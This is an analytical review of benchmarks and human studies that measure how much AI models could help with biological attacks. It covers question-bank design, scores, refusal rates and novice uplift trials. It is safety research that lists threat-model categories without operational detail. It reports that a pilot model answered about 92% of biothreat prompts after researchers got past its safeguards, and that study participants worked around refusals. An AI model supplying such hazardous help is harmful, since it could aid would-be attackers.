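SecureBio has written three more tests and has not published their questions. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test follow the design of the VCT but have no images. The first covers laboratory work with a few groups of viruses that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse, and the second covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The third test, World-Class Biology, poses research problems that only a handful of specialists could solve. It requires free-text answers, which graders check against a list of points a good answer must include and errors it must avoid.

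| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen | 100 | 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology | 200 | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

The last column and the expert reference scores come from Reflection AI's report. Small differences between the last two columns mean little, because the Human Pathogen questions come from a July 2026 release and the graders for World-Class Biology may have differed. The expert comparison can also rest on very few answers. One specialist outscored GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology but had answered only two questions.

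Together, the tests could help a developer check whether it has removed dangerous knowledge selectively. If the developer filters texts about dangerous viruses out of the training data, the Human Pathogen score should fall while the Molecular Biology score stays about the same. Mueller and Donoughe say that SecureBio has supplied lists of dangerous topics for such filtering and that developers of several leading models have used them. A test by another organisation would be a good second check, because experts who overlooked a subject in the lists may also have overlooked it in the questions.

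Refusals make the companion tests hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio also calculates a score from only the questions a model answered, and both models score higher than GPT-5.5 on this measure. But a model that answers one question in ten may be answering the least alarming ones, which could be easier or harder than the rest. A score on ten questions also has a margin of error of nearly 30 points. Reflection AI counts a refusal on these tests as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses often could score low under this rule even if it scores high on the questions it answers.

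### Comparison with WMDP and LAB-Bench

Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared the three public tests that developers most often used to assess biological risk in 2025. They consider the VCT substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

Their main reason is that its questions test unwritten know-how that would matter to someone trying to produce a dangerous virus. WMDP's questions often struck them as science quiz questions, possibly because its designers were thinking more about unlearning than about practical laboratory work. LAB-Bench resembles laboratory work, but it covers biology in general and relies on published information.

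Ho and Berg also object that the errors planted in LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA may not resemble the mistakes people make. An attacker could also look up the correct protocol and would then not need a model to find the error. The VCT avoids both problems because its questions are based on experiments that went wrong and the correct answers are hard to look up.

The VCT also had the advantage of being harder. It was the only one of the three tests that was not largely saturated by mid-2025. AI Frontiers reports that o1, a model from 2024, scored about 87% on WMDP, where human experts scored 60%.

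People disagree about how well the VCT results indicate risk. An AI Frontiers article argues that they answer earlier doubts about whether models with high WMDP scores could help with practical work. It says that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes used to have such skills, and none felt inclined to start a pandemic. By its reasoning, if models give hundreds of millions of people the same skills, the chance that one of them will try rises by orders of magnitude. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the article, heads the Center for AI Safety, which helped to create the test.

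That argument depends on access to a model being equivalent to having a virologist's skills, which a test of models alone can't establish. Ho and Berg are more cautious. They think the VCT result lends special credibility to the idea that models could help an amateur, because the questions are so difficult and practical, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any written test of this kind. SecureBio's own leaders, Mueller and Donoughe, say it is an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

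### Know-how that can't be put into words

The VCT's main advantage over the other two tests is that it covers tacit knowledge, but it can cover only the part that people can write down. A violin student who has learned that a scratchy tone often comes from pressing too hard with the bow can answer a written question about it, but may still be unable to play a clean note. Ho and Berg call the part that a written test misses *somatic* tacit knowledge, meaning physical skill that people acquire by doing the work.

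The VCT measures knowledge that one researcher can teach another, which SecureBio describes as what researchers pass on in lab meetings and hallway conversations. The images also test some visual skill, such as recognising that cells look unhealthy, but no question tests whether someone can handle the cells without contaminating them.

Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overrate manual skill, because virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses treat it as one of several obstacles and not as the most important. Much of what is called tacit knowledge is also not physical, so people who expected tacit knowledge as a whole to stop amateurs should be less confident now that models do well on the VCT. Those who were relying on manual skill alone have little reason to change their minds, and only tests in a physical laboratory could settle the disagreement over how much that skill matters.

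Each question also supplies a clear account of the experiment, the relevant details and a list of possible explanations, whereas a beginner might not notice that anything had gone wrong, or might leave out the one detail that mattered. SecureBio acknowledges that asking such precise questions already takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to that point. From there, the test covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail to solve without experienced help.

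Real help would also take more than one exchange. The model might ask for another picture, suggest a check and revise its advice after hearing the result. The VCT measures only a single reply, and Cai calls it "pretty limited" for that reason. A model could be more useful in conversation than its score indicates, because it can ask for missing information, or less useful, because the user may misunderstand its advice.

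SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model that matched their own performance on such problems would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains. All of them said they were not using language models in their work at the time.

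## Banks built from a threat analysis: the biothreat benchmark framework and Meta's private test

The Virology Capabilities Test is based on problems that virologists had met in the laboratory, so its coverage depends on what its writers had experienced. Two companies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, instead listed what someone would have to accomplish to carry out a biological attack, then wrote questions for each part. Their first version, from 2025, covers only bacteria.

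Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) wanted to fix what they saw as gaps in earlier banks. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, they argue that a set of separate questions can hide the threat. A model might get a reassuringly low score of 25%, but the questions it answered correctly might together explain how to complete one important task. A score can also overstate the threat, because if twenty questions depend on one underlying skill, a single improvement in that skill is counted twenty times.

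They also think that earlier banks concentrate on sophisticated weapons, although attackers with little training are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. These banks also hardly cover the planning and concealment that an attack involves alongside the biology. WMDP had threat models too, but its biology score is a single percentage that doesn't show which parts of the threat a model can answer questions about.

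### From categories to prompts

The framework has five levels. For someone opening a restaurant, a *category* might be "premises", an *element* within it "the kitchen" and a *task* "install ventilation". A *query* is something they would need to find out, such as how much airflow a gas range requires. A *prompt* is the exact text they would type into a model, and one query may need several prompts.

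Ten biosecurity experts helped define the upper levels. Their current and past employers included the FBI, the White House science office and several universities. The experts settled on nine categories: weapon determination, target selection, agent determination, acquisition, production, weaponization, delivery and execution, attack enhancement, and operational security. Under these they placed 27 elements and 117 tasks. For each task they recorded whether it was essential or only helpful, and how much they thought a language model could contribute. They were asked for tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years.

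Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology then wrote the queries. Every task went to at least three of them, including one expert. The writers produced 2,991 queries, which the researchers cut to 1,361 by removing duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general.

More than 7,000 candidate prompts came from people writing prompts for the project, red-teaming and existing question banks, according to *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025). After removing duplicates and checking quality, the researchers kept 1,010 and named the set the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3. The prompts ask for long written answers, and B3 has no answer key, so experts have to judge each response.

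### The web-search check

A model that repeats what anyone can find online adds little to an attacker's abilities, so the researchers tried to answer each candidate question with ordinary search tools and kept those they could not easily answer correctly this way. For each, they recorded one of four reasons: the answer might not be online, it required analysis beyond a simple search, finding it could take hours, or the search had led to a wrong answer.

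These reasons describe different kinds of help. If an answer would take several hours to find, a model saves time, which matters less to a patient attacker than an answer they could never have found. In the pilot test, the model's accuracy was almost the same whatever the reason, with experts rating 87% to 90% of its answers in each of the four groups as at least mostly accurate.

B3's flexibility also weakens the check. The researchers searched with one organism in each prompt, but users can substitute another, as happened with some prompts in the pilot. A search that fails for one organism may succeed for a better-documented one.

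### What the pilot found

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave the prompts to one model whose weights anyone can download. After the researchers tried to get past its safeguards, the model refused only about 8% of the prompts. They would expect a safe model to refuse most of them even then. They withheld the model's name because it answered so freely.

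Fifteen experts, including microbiologists, biodefence specialists and people who study covert operations, each rated roughly 200 to 400 of the answers. They scored accuracy, completeness and hazard from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted how many answers reached a cautious threshold of 6 and a more tolerant one of 8.

| Expert rating | Average | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
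| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The researchers concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ at the cautious threshold. That conclusion depends heavily on the hazard ratings. Their totals imply that about 40% of the answers were both accurate and fairly complete at that threshold. Search tools had handled these prompts badly, so all of those answers seem to count as uplift. Requiring a high hazard rating as well cuts the figure to 10%.

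Many of the prompts may ask for information that is hard to find but not very dangerous, which would make them less useful as a test of risk than the selection process suggests. Or the experts, who rated one answer at a time, may have been unable to see what several harmless-looking answers would add up to, which is the problem the framework was meant to solve.

The hazard rating also dominates the combined score that the researchers calculate for each answer. With hazard $S$, accuracy $A$ and completeness $C$, its core appears to be

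$$5S + \frac{AC}{2}$$

followed by adjustments for novelty, how readily a user would accept the answer, and how often the model refuses. The published formula multiplies the two parts, which would allow scores of 2,500 before the adjustments. Adding them gives a scale from 0 to 100, which fits the published thresholds of 55 and 70. It also turns the average ratings into a score of about 35, close to the reported average of 33. On this reading, a perfectly accurate and complete answer that experts consider harmless scores 50 before adjustments and stays below both thresholds.

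The results leave out some disagreement between experts, because the researchers discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. They say this moved the medians by less than 2%, but the amount of disagreement would be useful to know, because a bank without an answer key depends entirely on its raters. If a developer tests its next model with a stricter panel, the score could rise or fall without any change in the model's knowledge.

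Testing one model also can't show whether the bank can be used to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The pilot shows, as the researchers say, that the procedure works in practice and costs less than red-teaming, but it gives no evidence that models with worse grades would help an attacker more.

### Does the bank cover the threat?

The structure makes gaps visible. A developer can see which category a dangerous answer belongs to, and can replace the questions for one task when technology changes without rebuilding the rest. But the pilot used little of that structure. It reported the share of worrying answers in each category, but not whether the model had supplied everything needed for any single task. It could therefore have missed a model like the one in the researchers' example, with its dangerous 25%.

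An average can't settle this even when every question has a label. A model that averages 80% across a project's five essential steps might succeed 80% of the time at each, independently, and so complete the whole project about a third of the time. Or it might be perfect at four steps and always fail the fifth, in which case it would never complete the project, although a person might get past that step some other way. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, argues on the same grounds for choosing tasks that match the steps of a pathway, so that evaluators can estimate success on the whole pathway.

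Nemesys Insights has since used a scoring method closer to this. For a small human study in Reflection AI's report on Beam, it developed 14 weighted criteria for grading complete plans. The criteria made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan had successfully progressed through its stages, which a long list of separate prompts can't measure.

Coverage also shrank between the tasks and the results, most of all in the areas that earlier banks had neglected. Attack enhancement and operational security made up 18 of the 117 tasks (15%) and 125 of the 1,361 queries (9%), but only about 47 of the rated answers in the pilot (less than 4%). The pilot count is calculated from the published percentages, which fit a total of about 1,228 answers, not the 942 given in the paper. The totals may differ because the researchers ran some prompts with more than one organism.

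Search tools may answer operational questions well. If so, few of those questions could show uplift, and the thinning would be justified. But the thinning still leaves little evidence about those categories. None of the roughly 29 answers on operational security reached the cautious threshold on all three ratings, but with so few answers the true rate could be as high as about 10%, the same as for the whole bank.

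The complaint that earlier banks neglected planning has better support. Target selection, which is mostly not laboratory work, had the largest share of answers above the cautious threshold on the combined score, at 19%, compared with 5% for acquisition. A gap this large is hard to explain by chance alone, although the researchers read the categories as broadly similar.

The pilot provides less evidence about different kinds of attacker. Non-experts helped write the questions, but the results aren't broken down by the skill an attacker would need to use the answers. Ackerman and colleagues concede that, to their knowledge, nobody involved has planned a biological attack. They recommend combining the bank with red-teaming because a determined attacker might think of a route that isn't on their list. The list also leaves out viruses, automated laboratories and specialised biological design tools.

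### Stand-in agents and Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy

B3 names dangerous organisms, which its designers consider acceptable because the bank contains no answers. They worry about tests that use a *stand-in agent*, an organism or toxin with similar properties but less potential for harm. Laboratory work with a tightly controlled organism usually has less public documentation than work with a common one, but the controlled organism's history as a weapon may have more. A model could therefore know either less or more about the dangerous organism than about its stand-in.

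Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy relies on stand-ins, and Frontier Design Group helped to build it. Outside experts first identified laboratory workflows relevant to acquiring, producing and processing dangerous bacteria, viruses and toxins. They then mapped these workflows onto stand-ins and wrote questions about tacit knowledge and about experiments that had failed. Meta keeps the questions private. It gave 200 single-answer and 100 multiple-response items to the four open models in its 2026 report, with these results and 95% margins:

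| Model | Single answer | Multiple response |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% ± 5.3 | 42.2% ± 8.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.8% ± 6.0 | 40.7% ± 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 71.1% ± 6.2 | 35.2% ± 8.8 |
| CWM | 69.5% ± 5.5 | 28.7% ± 7.5 |

Judging by the first column, these models seem to have mastered most of the subject, but the second column suggests the reverse. Guessing explains part of the gap. If the single-answer items have four options, the usual correction for guessing lowers those scores to between 59% and 69%. Strict marking could explain much of the rest. A model that judges each of five statements correctly about 80% of the time would get all five right on about 33% of items, which is within the second column's range.

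The difficulty of the questions also affects scores. Meta has another private test, the BioProtocol Proxy, with 400 single-answer items about laboratory protocols for 15 stand-in agents. The same models scored only 44% to 51% on it. Since a single-answer test can be this hard, the gap between the two columns may partly reflect different questions, not only the format.

The models rank in the same order in both formats, but their scores are further apart on the multiple-response items. The gap between first and last is 7 points in the first column and 13.5 points in the second. If the scores are independent, the margins of error on those gaps are 7.6 and 11.6 points. Only the second gap exceeds its margin, and it is weak evidence of a real difference because it is the largest of six possible comparisons.

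The four models rank in the same order on all three SecureBio tests that Meta ran, including the one on routine molecular biology. Questions derived from an attacker's workflow therefore added nothing to the ranking of these models. Any advantage they have must come from the scores themselves, since a high score on relevant workflows should be more worrying than a high score on routine methods. But Meta gives no expert baseline for the workflow test, so readers can't tell whether a specialist or a beginner would score 70%.

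Stand-ins do have a practical benefit, because safeguards that react to the name of a dangerous organism are less likely to interfere. Only gpt-oss-120b refused a noticeable share of the questions, at 3% to 4%. By contrast, Claude Opus 4 refused most of SecureBio's questions about human pathogens.

As with WMDP's milder questions, a high score can mislead if a developer has filtered the dangerous material out of the training data. Meta could test whether knowledge of the stand-in organisms carries over to the dangerous ones by giving one model matching questions about both, under secure conditions, and publishing only the difference in scores. Ackerman and colleagues could make a similar comparison with their pilot data, because they ran many of the same prompts with different organisms.

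### OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test

OpenAI has used a third private bank, built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, since at least 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 60 questions with four options each, covering five stages of creating a biological threat. The tacit-knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field. An outsider would have to track down the researchers who wrote relevant papers or know someone who does the work. The troubleshooting questions are supposed to have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure.

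The test's 60 questions average 12 per stage. A score of 80% on 12 questions has a margin of error of about 23 points, so the test covers every stage but can't measure knowledge of any one stage precisely. The same score on all 60 questions still has a margin of 10 points.

OpenAI compares models with a *consensus* expert baseline of 80%, which is the score from marking the most common expert answer to each question against the key. This standard is demanding because pooling cancels out many individual mistakes. The median expert scored 57%, according to OpenAI's 2024 report on o1. Every model in that report beat the median but none reached the consensus, so whether the models counted as better or worse than experts depended on the baseline.

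The consensus figure also means that the experts' most common answer differed from the answer key on about 12 of the 60 questions. Those questions may test something only a few specialists know, as OpenAI intended, or the key may be wrong on some of them. Another group of specialists could find out if they had access to the questions.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 81.67%, just above the threshold. That score is 49 correct answers out of 60, and the threshold is 48.

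GPT-6 Astra's result in September was harder to interpret because the model often declined to answer. It scored 63.33%, or 38 questions. When OpenAI counted the 16 refusals and deliberately limited answers as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 questions, which is an upper bound. The model would have scored about 70% if it had guessed on those 16 questions, and about 86% if it had done as well on them as on the other 44. The threshold lies between these two estimates. The raw score is below the 69% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o in 2024, using the consensus of ten answers, but this doesn't mean the newer model knows less biology.

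OpenAI calls the test uncontaminated because the company built it in-house and never published it. But OpenAI has given the same kind of test to several generations of its models, and outsiders have to trust that neither the questions nor the models' answers have entered later training data.

### What a developer could disclose

Most leading developers now run private biosecurity tests, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. Ho and Berg found the methods and results of many such tests very opaque. They doubt that fear of spreading dangerous information fully explains this.

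The biothreat framework's public papers describe much of its design but withhold the dangerous parts. They name the categories, give the number of tasks and queries, and explain who wrote them and how. They omit the ordered list of tasks, which could serve as a blueprint for an attack, and the details of the last four categories. People with a record of work on AI safety can request the full outline of categories and elements.

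That openness has already made it possible to find an error that readers could not have noticed from a letter grade alone. One combined measure counts answers that are either hazardous or both accurate and complete. The pilot paper reports it as 47.6% overall at the cautious threshold but 76% to 94% in every category, which is impossible. The category figures apparently include answers that passed on accuracy alone.

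Developers of a private multiple-choice bank can safely publish the number of items, the number of options, the refusal rate and the conditions under which experts took the test. OpenAI does this better for its other troubleshooting test, reporting that 12 PhD-level experts set the baseline and that the 80th percentile was 36.4%. McCaslin and colleagues offer sample wording that describes the assumed attacker, including their training and budget, and states that the questions don't cover pathogens that people have used as weapons.

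Developers could also publish how models score when shown only the answer options, without the questions. This check exposed the shortcuts in WMDP-Bio, and publishing the score for Meta's 200 single-answer items would reveal no biology. Without that score, outsiders can't tell how much of a 70% result on the full questions comes from shortcuts.

Other faults don't show up in summary numbers. An outsider can't tell whether a private answer key is right, whether a question needs hands-on experience or whether a stand-in resembles the organism it replaces. Specialists would have to read the questions under a confidentiality agreement to find these faults, then publish an error rate. The specialists should come from an organisation that didn't write the test, so Frontier Design Group shouldn't review Meta's bank.

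## Novices answering the same questions with and without models

The scores in the previous sections mostly show what models can answer on their own. Someone planning an attack would have to get that knowledge out of a model and recognise which parts were right. In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI or SecureBio, reported a study in which beginners answered questions from several of the same banks, either with help from models or with only the internet.

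### Who took part

Ten people did the written tests over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film, sociology or psychology. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person's scores with models could be compared with their own scores without them. A skilled searcher therefore raised the scores in both conditions.

Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer coding tasks. Each usually did one task, either with models or without. This part compares different people with and without models, so a few strong programmers in one group could shift the result.

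| Task set | Participants | Tasks used | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Non-science | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Non-science | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Non-science | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Non-science | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World-Class Biology | Non-science | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Non-science | 18 | 4 hours |
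| ABC-Bench (coding) | Technical | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-form virology | Technical | 1 | 13 hours |

When participants were allowed models, they could compare answers from several, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also ask Gemini Deep Research for a report based on web searches, at most once an hour. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a third of all messages. Without models, participants could use any website but had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. Everyone recorded a best guess and a confidence rating every half hour, and stopped when time ran out or they were no longer making progress.

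### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The main result is that beginners with models were 4.16 times more accurate than beginners without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. In one place, however, the paper describes the interval as belonging to an *odds ratio*, which is a different quantity. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If accuracy is $p_1$ with models and $p_0$ without them, then

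$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The paper also gives adjusted accuracies of about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, which help show whether 4.16 is an odds ratio or a ratio of accuracies. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. Multiplying the accuracy itself by 4.16 would give 21%. The figure is therefore almost certainly an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to an assisted accuracy of 12% to 27%.

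The two measures are fairly close here only because beginners rarely answered correctly without help. If they had answered 50% of questions correctly without help, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, which is 1.6 times as high. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the claim that accuracy was 4.16 times as high, and a reader who applied that multiplier to an easier test would greatly overestimate the effect.

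### Results on each test

Beginners did better with models on seven of the eight task sets. These are the main published scores, with those of experts and of models working alone where available:

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
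| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The gain on the Virology Capabilities Test is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of questions. Two people answered each of the 60 questions. If one of them could use models and the other couldn't, the 22.6-point gain has a margin of error of about 13 points.

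The comparison with experts is much less certain. Assisted beginners scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, all except Molecular Biology. But on the same assumption about who answered what, the assisted scores in the first three rows have margins of error of 11 to 15 points. The gaps between beginners and experts in those rows are only 5 to 10 points, so the order could easily change with other questions. The experts also had much less time per question. The results support the claim that models brought beginners into the range of experts working quickly, but not the claim that models made beginners better than experts.

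The largest gain came on a coding task from ABC-Bench, where people with models averaged 77.8% and people without them 16.7%. On another ABC-Bench task, both groups scored zero. About 15 people did each of these tasks, so either result could change considerably with a new group.

### The exception: long-form virology

Long-form virology is a single design problem in six parts. People with models scored 53.4% on it and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think models gave no clear advantage because every participant received the published paper describing the method and had two hours to study it. A model could add less here because participants had to understand a source they already had, whereas on other tasks beginners had to find the right source among many unsuitable ones.

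The participants' notes fit this explanation. One participant without models was stuck at first on an unfamiliar file format, then found its documentation clear enough to make progress. On the Human Pathogen test, by contrast, a participant without models complained that the available sources were far too complex to understand.

If the explanation is right, uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group already has, and an attacker with the key paper would gain less from a model than one who starts with a search engine. But the study didn't test the explanation by withholding the paper from some participants. The assisted group did better on one part and worse on three. The instructions for the last part accidentally left out a requirement, so the researchers graded people on seven criteria instead of the ten they had used for models.

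The lack of a gain is also weak evidence about other problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run studies of this kind. One warned that researchers have to narrow a misuse scenario to a single pathway to study it, and that finding no uplift on that pathway doesn't rule out uplift on others.

### Why people did worse than the models they used

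On the Molecular Biology test, the best model alone scored nearly twice as high as novices who had models to help them, and on LAB-Bench it scored 18 points higher. The models answered in a single attempt, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, web search and several models to compare.

That strategy depends on knowing in advance which model is best, and participants could not know this. The models' average score is a fairer comparison, and on the Human Pathogen test it was almost the same as the assisted beginners' score. Refusals may have lowered the models' average more than the beginners' score, since a person can switch to another model when one refuses.

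On Humanity's Last Exam, novices using models scored higher than the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions, but the evidence for this is thin. The novices' score of 27.8% would fit 5 right answers out of 18, and one fewer would have lowered it to 22.2%, about the same as the best model's score. Some participants had also found questions from this test online.

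People using an AI system often do worse than the system does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. Working together helped when the human was better than the AI system and hurt when the AI system was better. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later review that covers many more results and updates automatically, people with AI beat people without it by about half a standard deviation, but fell about a third of a standard deviation short of the better of the person or the AI system alone. The results varied widely between experiments.

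A medical study shows where knowledge gets lost between a model and its user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of illnesses and asked them to name possible causes. Three models from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full description. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one in only about 69% of cases, often because people had left out important symptoms. Participants also often failed to pick out the good advice. Fewer than 34.5% of those who used a model put a relevant condition in their answer, a lower share than among people without one.

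The biology participants could avoid most of the first loss because they could paste a complete written question, often with the answer options, into a model. They asked a model directly for the answer in about 80% of cases. Their main difficulty was deciding what to believe. Participants tried to check the models' output in 83% of cases, and in about half they were unsure which model to trust. One participant saw Claude and Gemini disagree about whether a step was safe for the cells and had to search elsewhere to settle it.

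Checking a model's answer helps only if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and a beginner may reject good advice as readily as bad. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and they think too little trust explains part of the shortfall. It is unclear whether deferring raised the scores, because people may also defer more on questions where the models agree and are usually right.

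### Reading a model's score as a user's ability

A model's score is a poor estimate of what its user will score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% alone and o3 scored 43.8%. Beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which closed about 70% of the gap to Gemini's score and 58% of the gap to o3's. These comparisons are rough because the beginners answered only a sample of the questions and used a mixture of models.

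The shortfall also varies between models, so evaluators can't simply subtract a fixed amount. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had online workers answer 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of either GPT-4o or a much smaller model. Alone, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than the smaller model. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. People sometimes caught the smaller model's mistakes, while their vague questions made GPT-4o less accurate. A large improvement in a model's score on a question bank may therefore mean a much smaller improvement for its users.

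How well a model alone answered a question also only moderately predicted whether its users would get that question right, with a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected a correlation of around 0.9 if people had simply passed on the models' answers. In the medical study, the models' scores on 236 exam questions about the same illnesses were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. When a model played the patient in place of a person, the results hardly predicted those of real users.

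A user who learns which questions to trust a strong model on could close much of the gap without any improvement in the model, so the lower, assisted score is not the limit of what a model makes possible. METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, points out that trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it, and that many people may be slow to learn. Someone interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that a trial measures how well people use a model now, while a developer deciding on a release wants to know how well they will use it after a few years of practice.

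### How far the results extend

The written tests produced hundreds of answers, but from only ten people. Answers from the same person are correlated, so the margins of error above are too narrow. Adding questions would not make the ten people more representative of the public. Some participants had experience in testing models and writing prompts, which probably helped them. They may not all have been complete beginners in biology, since one participant's notes on LAB-Bench mention past laboratory work.

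Participants also knew when they had a model. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a problem for nearly all such studies, because researchers can't disguise a conversation with a chatbot. In this study, people who expected to fail without a model could have given up early on the unassisted questions, which would make the uplift look larger. Most of those doing the written tests were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, and they could stop when they felt stuck. After each unassisted task, a form also asked them which obstacles a model might have helped them overcome.

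Other features of the design could have made the benefit of using a model look smaller. Participants were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to use a model when they weren't supposed to, but the researchers couldn't rule it out. The same people also worked in both conditions, so biology they learned from a model on one question could help them on a later question without one. Participants scored 5.1% on the virology test without a model, which suggests that neither effect was large there.

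Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through the study, and the researchers added it to the models participants could choose. Only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results. The age of the models matters more, because GPT-5.5 has since scored well above all of them on the virology test, and a human study costs more to rerun on a new model than a question bank does. ChatBench gives a reason to expect users' scores to rise less than the models' scores have.

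The finding about safeguards needs similar caution. Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused. This figure is based on a language model's judgment of whether each participant's notes mentioned trouble with refusals. Participants who didn't mention trouble didn't necessarily find the safeguards easy to pass. The percentages also fit a total of 77 cases, more than the 57 people in the study, so some people were probably counted once for each test they took. Several of the tests cover ordinary biology, which models have little reason to refuse. Still, refusals didn't prevent a large gain on the Human Pathogen questions, where safeguards should have mattered most.

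### Which step from score to harm the study tests

The study tests whether people can obtain and use the knowledge that models contain. It provides good evidence that mid-2025 models could give usable specialist biology knowledge to people who could find little of it on the web, at least when those people had a well-written question to work from.

That condition rarely holds in a laboratory, where a beginner has to describe the problem and then judge the advice without an answer key. When assisted participants said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for unassisted ones. A confident mistake that loses one point on a test could waste weeks of laboratory work.

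The study's outcomes are themselves answers to questions, so they can't confirm that the questions measure the right knowledge. If a model picks the correct option because of a clue in the option's wording, a novice who copies that choice also gets the point. One participant with access to models wrote of finding answers more than learning the underlying principles. Such a person may lack the understanding to solve a slightly different problem. The longer coding tasks are better evidence of useful help because participants had to produce working results.

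The study did not test physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested beginners in a laboratory and found no significant gain in completing the main sequence of tasks. How much the difference between the written and laboratory results matters depends on who does the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, describes a beginner who designs an experiment with a model and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The beginner's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and the written gains would be more worrying.

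## A laboratory trial: do high scores mean practical help?

The written tests did not require anyone to keep cells alive or work out why their own experiment had failed. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) base the sceptics' case on this gap. They describe a biological attack as a series of steps from a malicious intention to an idea, a genetic sequence and then a live organism, which the attacker must grow, test and release. Finding information is an early step. The later ones require specialist training, a well-equipped laboratory and materials that are hard to get. They cite some estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

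Peppin and colleagues also reviewed the studies that existed in early 2025. Three had compared people who used a model to plan an attack with people who had only the internet. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in all three. The research organisation RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported a minor benefit but didn't make clear whether chance could explain it. RAND and OpenAI graded plans and answers, so even a clear benefit would not have shown whether models help with laboratory work.

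An attack that requires many steps is unlikely to succeed, but help with one step can still matter. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers could find the information they needed, and one in a thousand of those could do everything else. One in 10,000 would then succeed. If models raised the 10% to 40%, four in 10,000 would succeed, which is still rare but four times as many. This calculation probably exaggerates the increase, because people who can't find the information without a model are likely to be worse than average at the laboratory work too. Only a laboratory trial can measure how much worse they are and whether a model can help with that work as well.

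### Question banks as one tier of evidence

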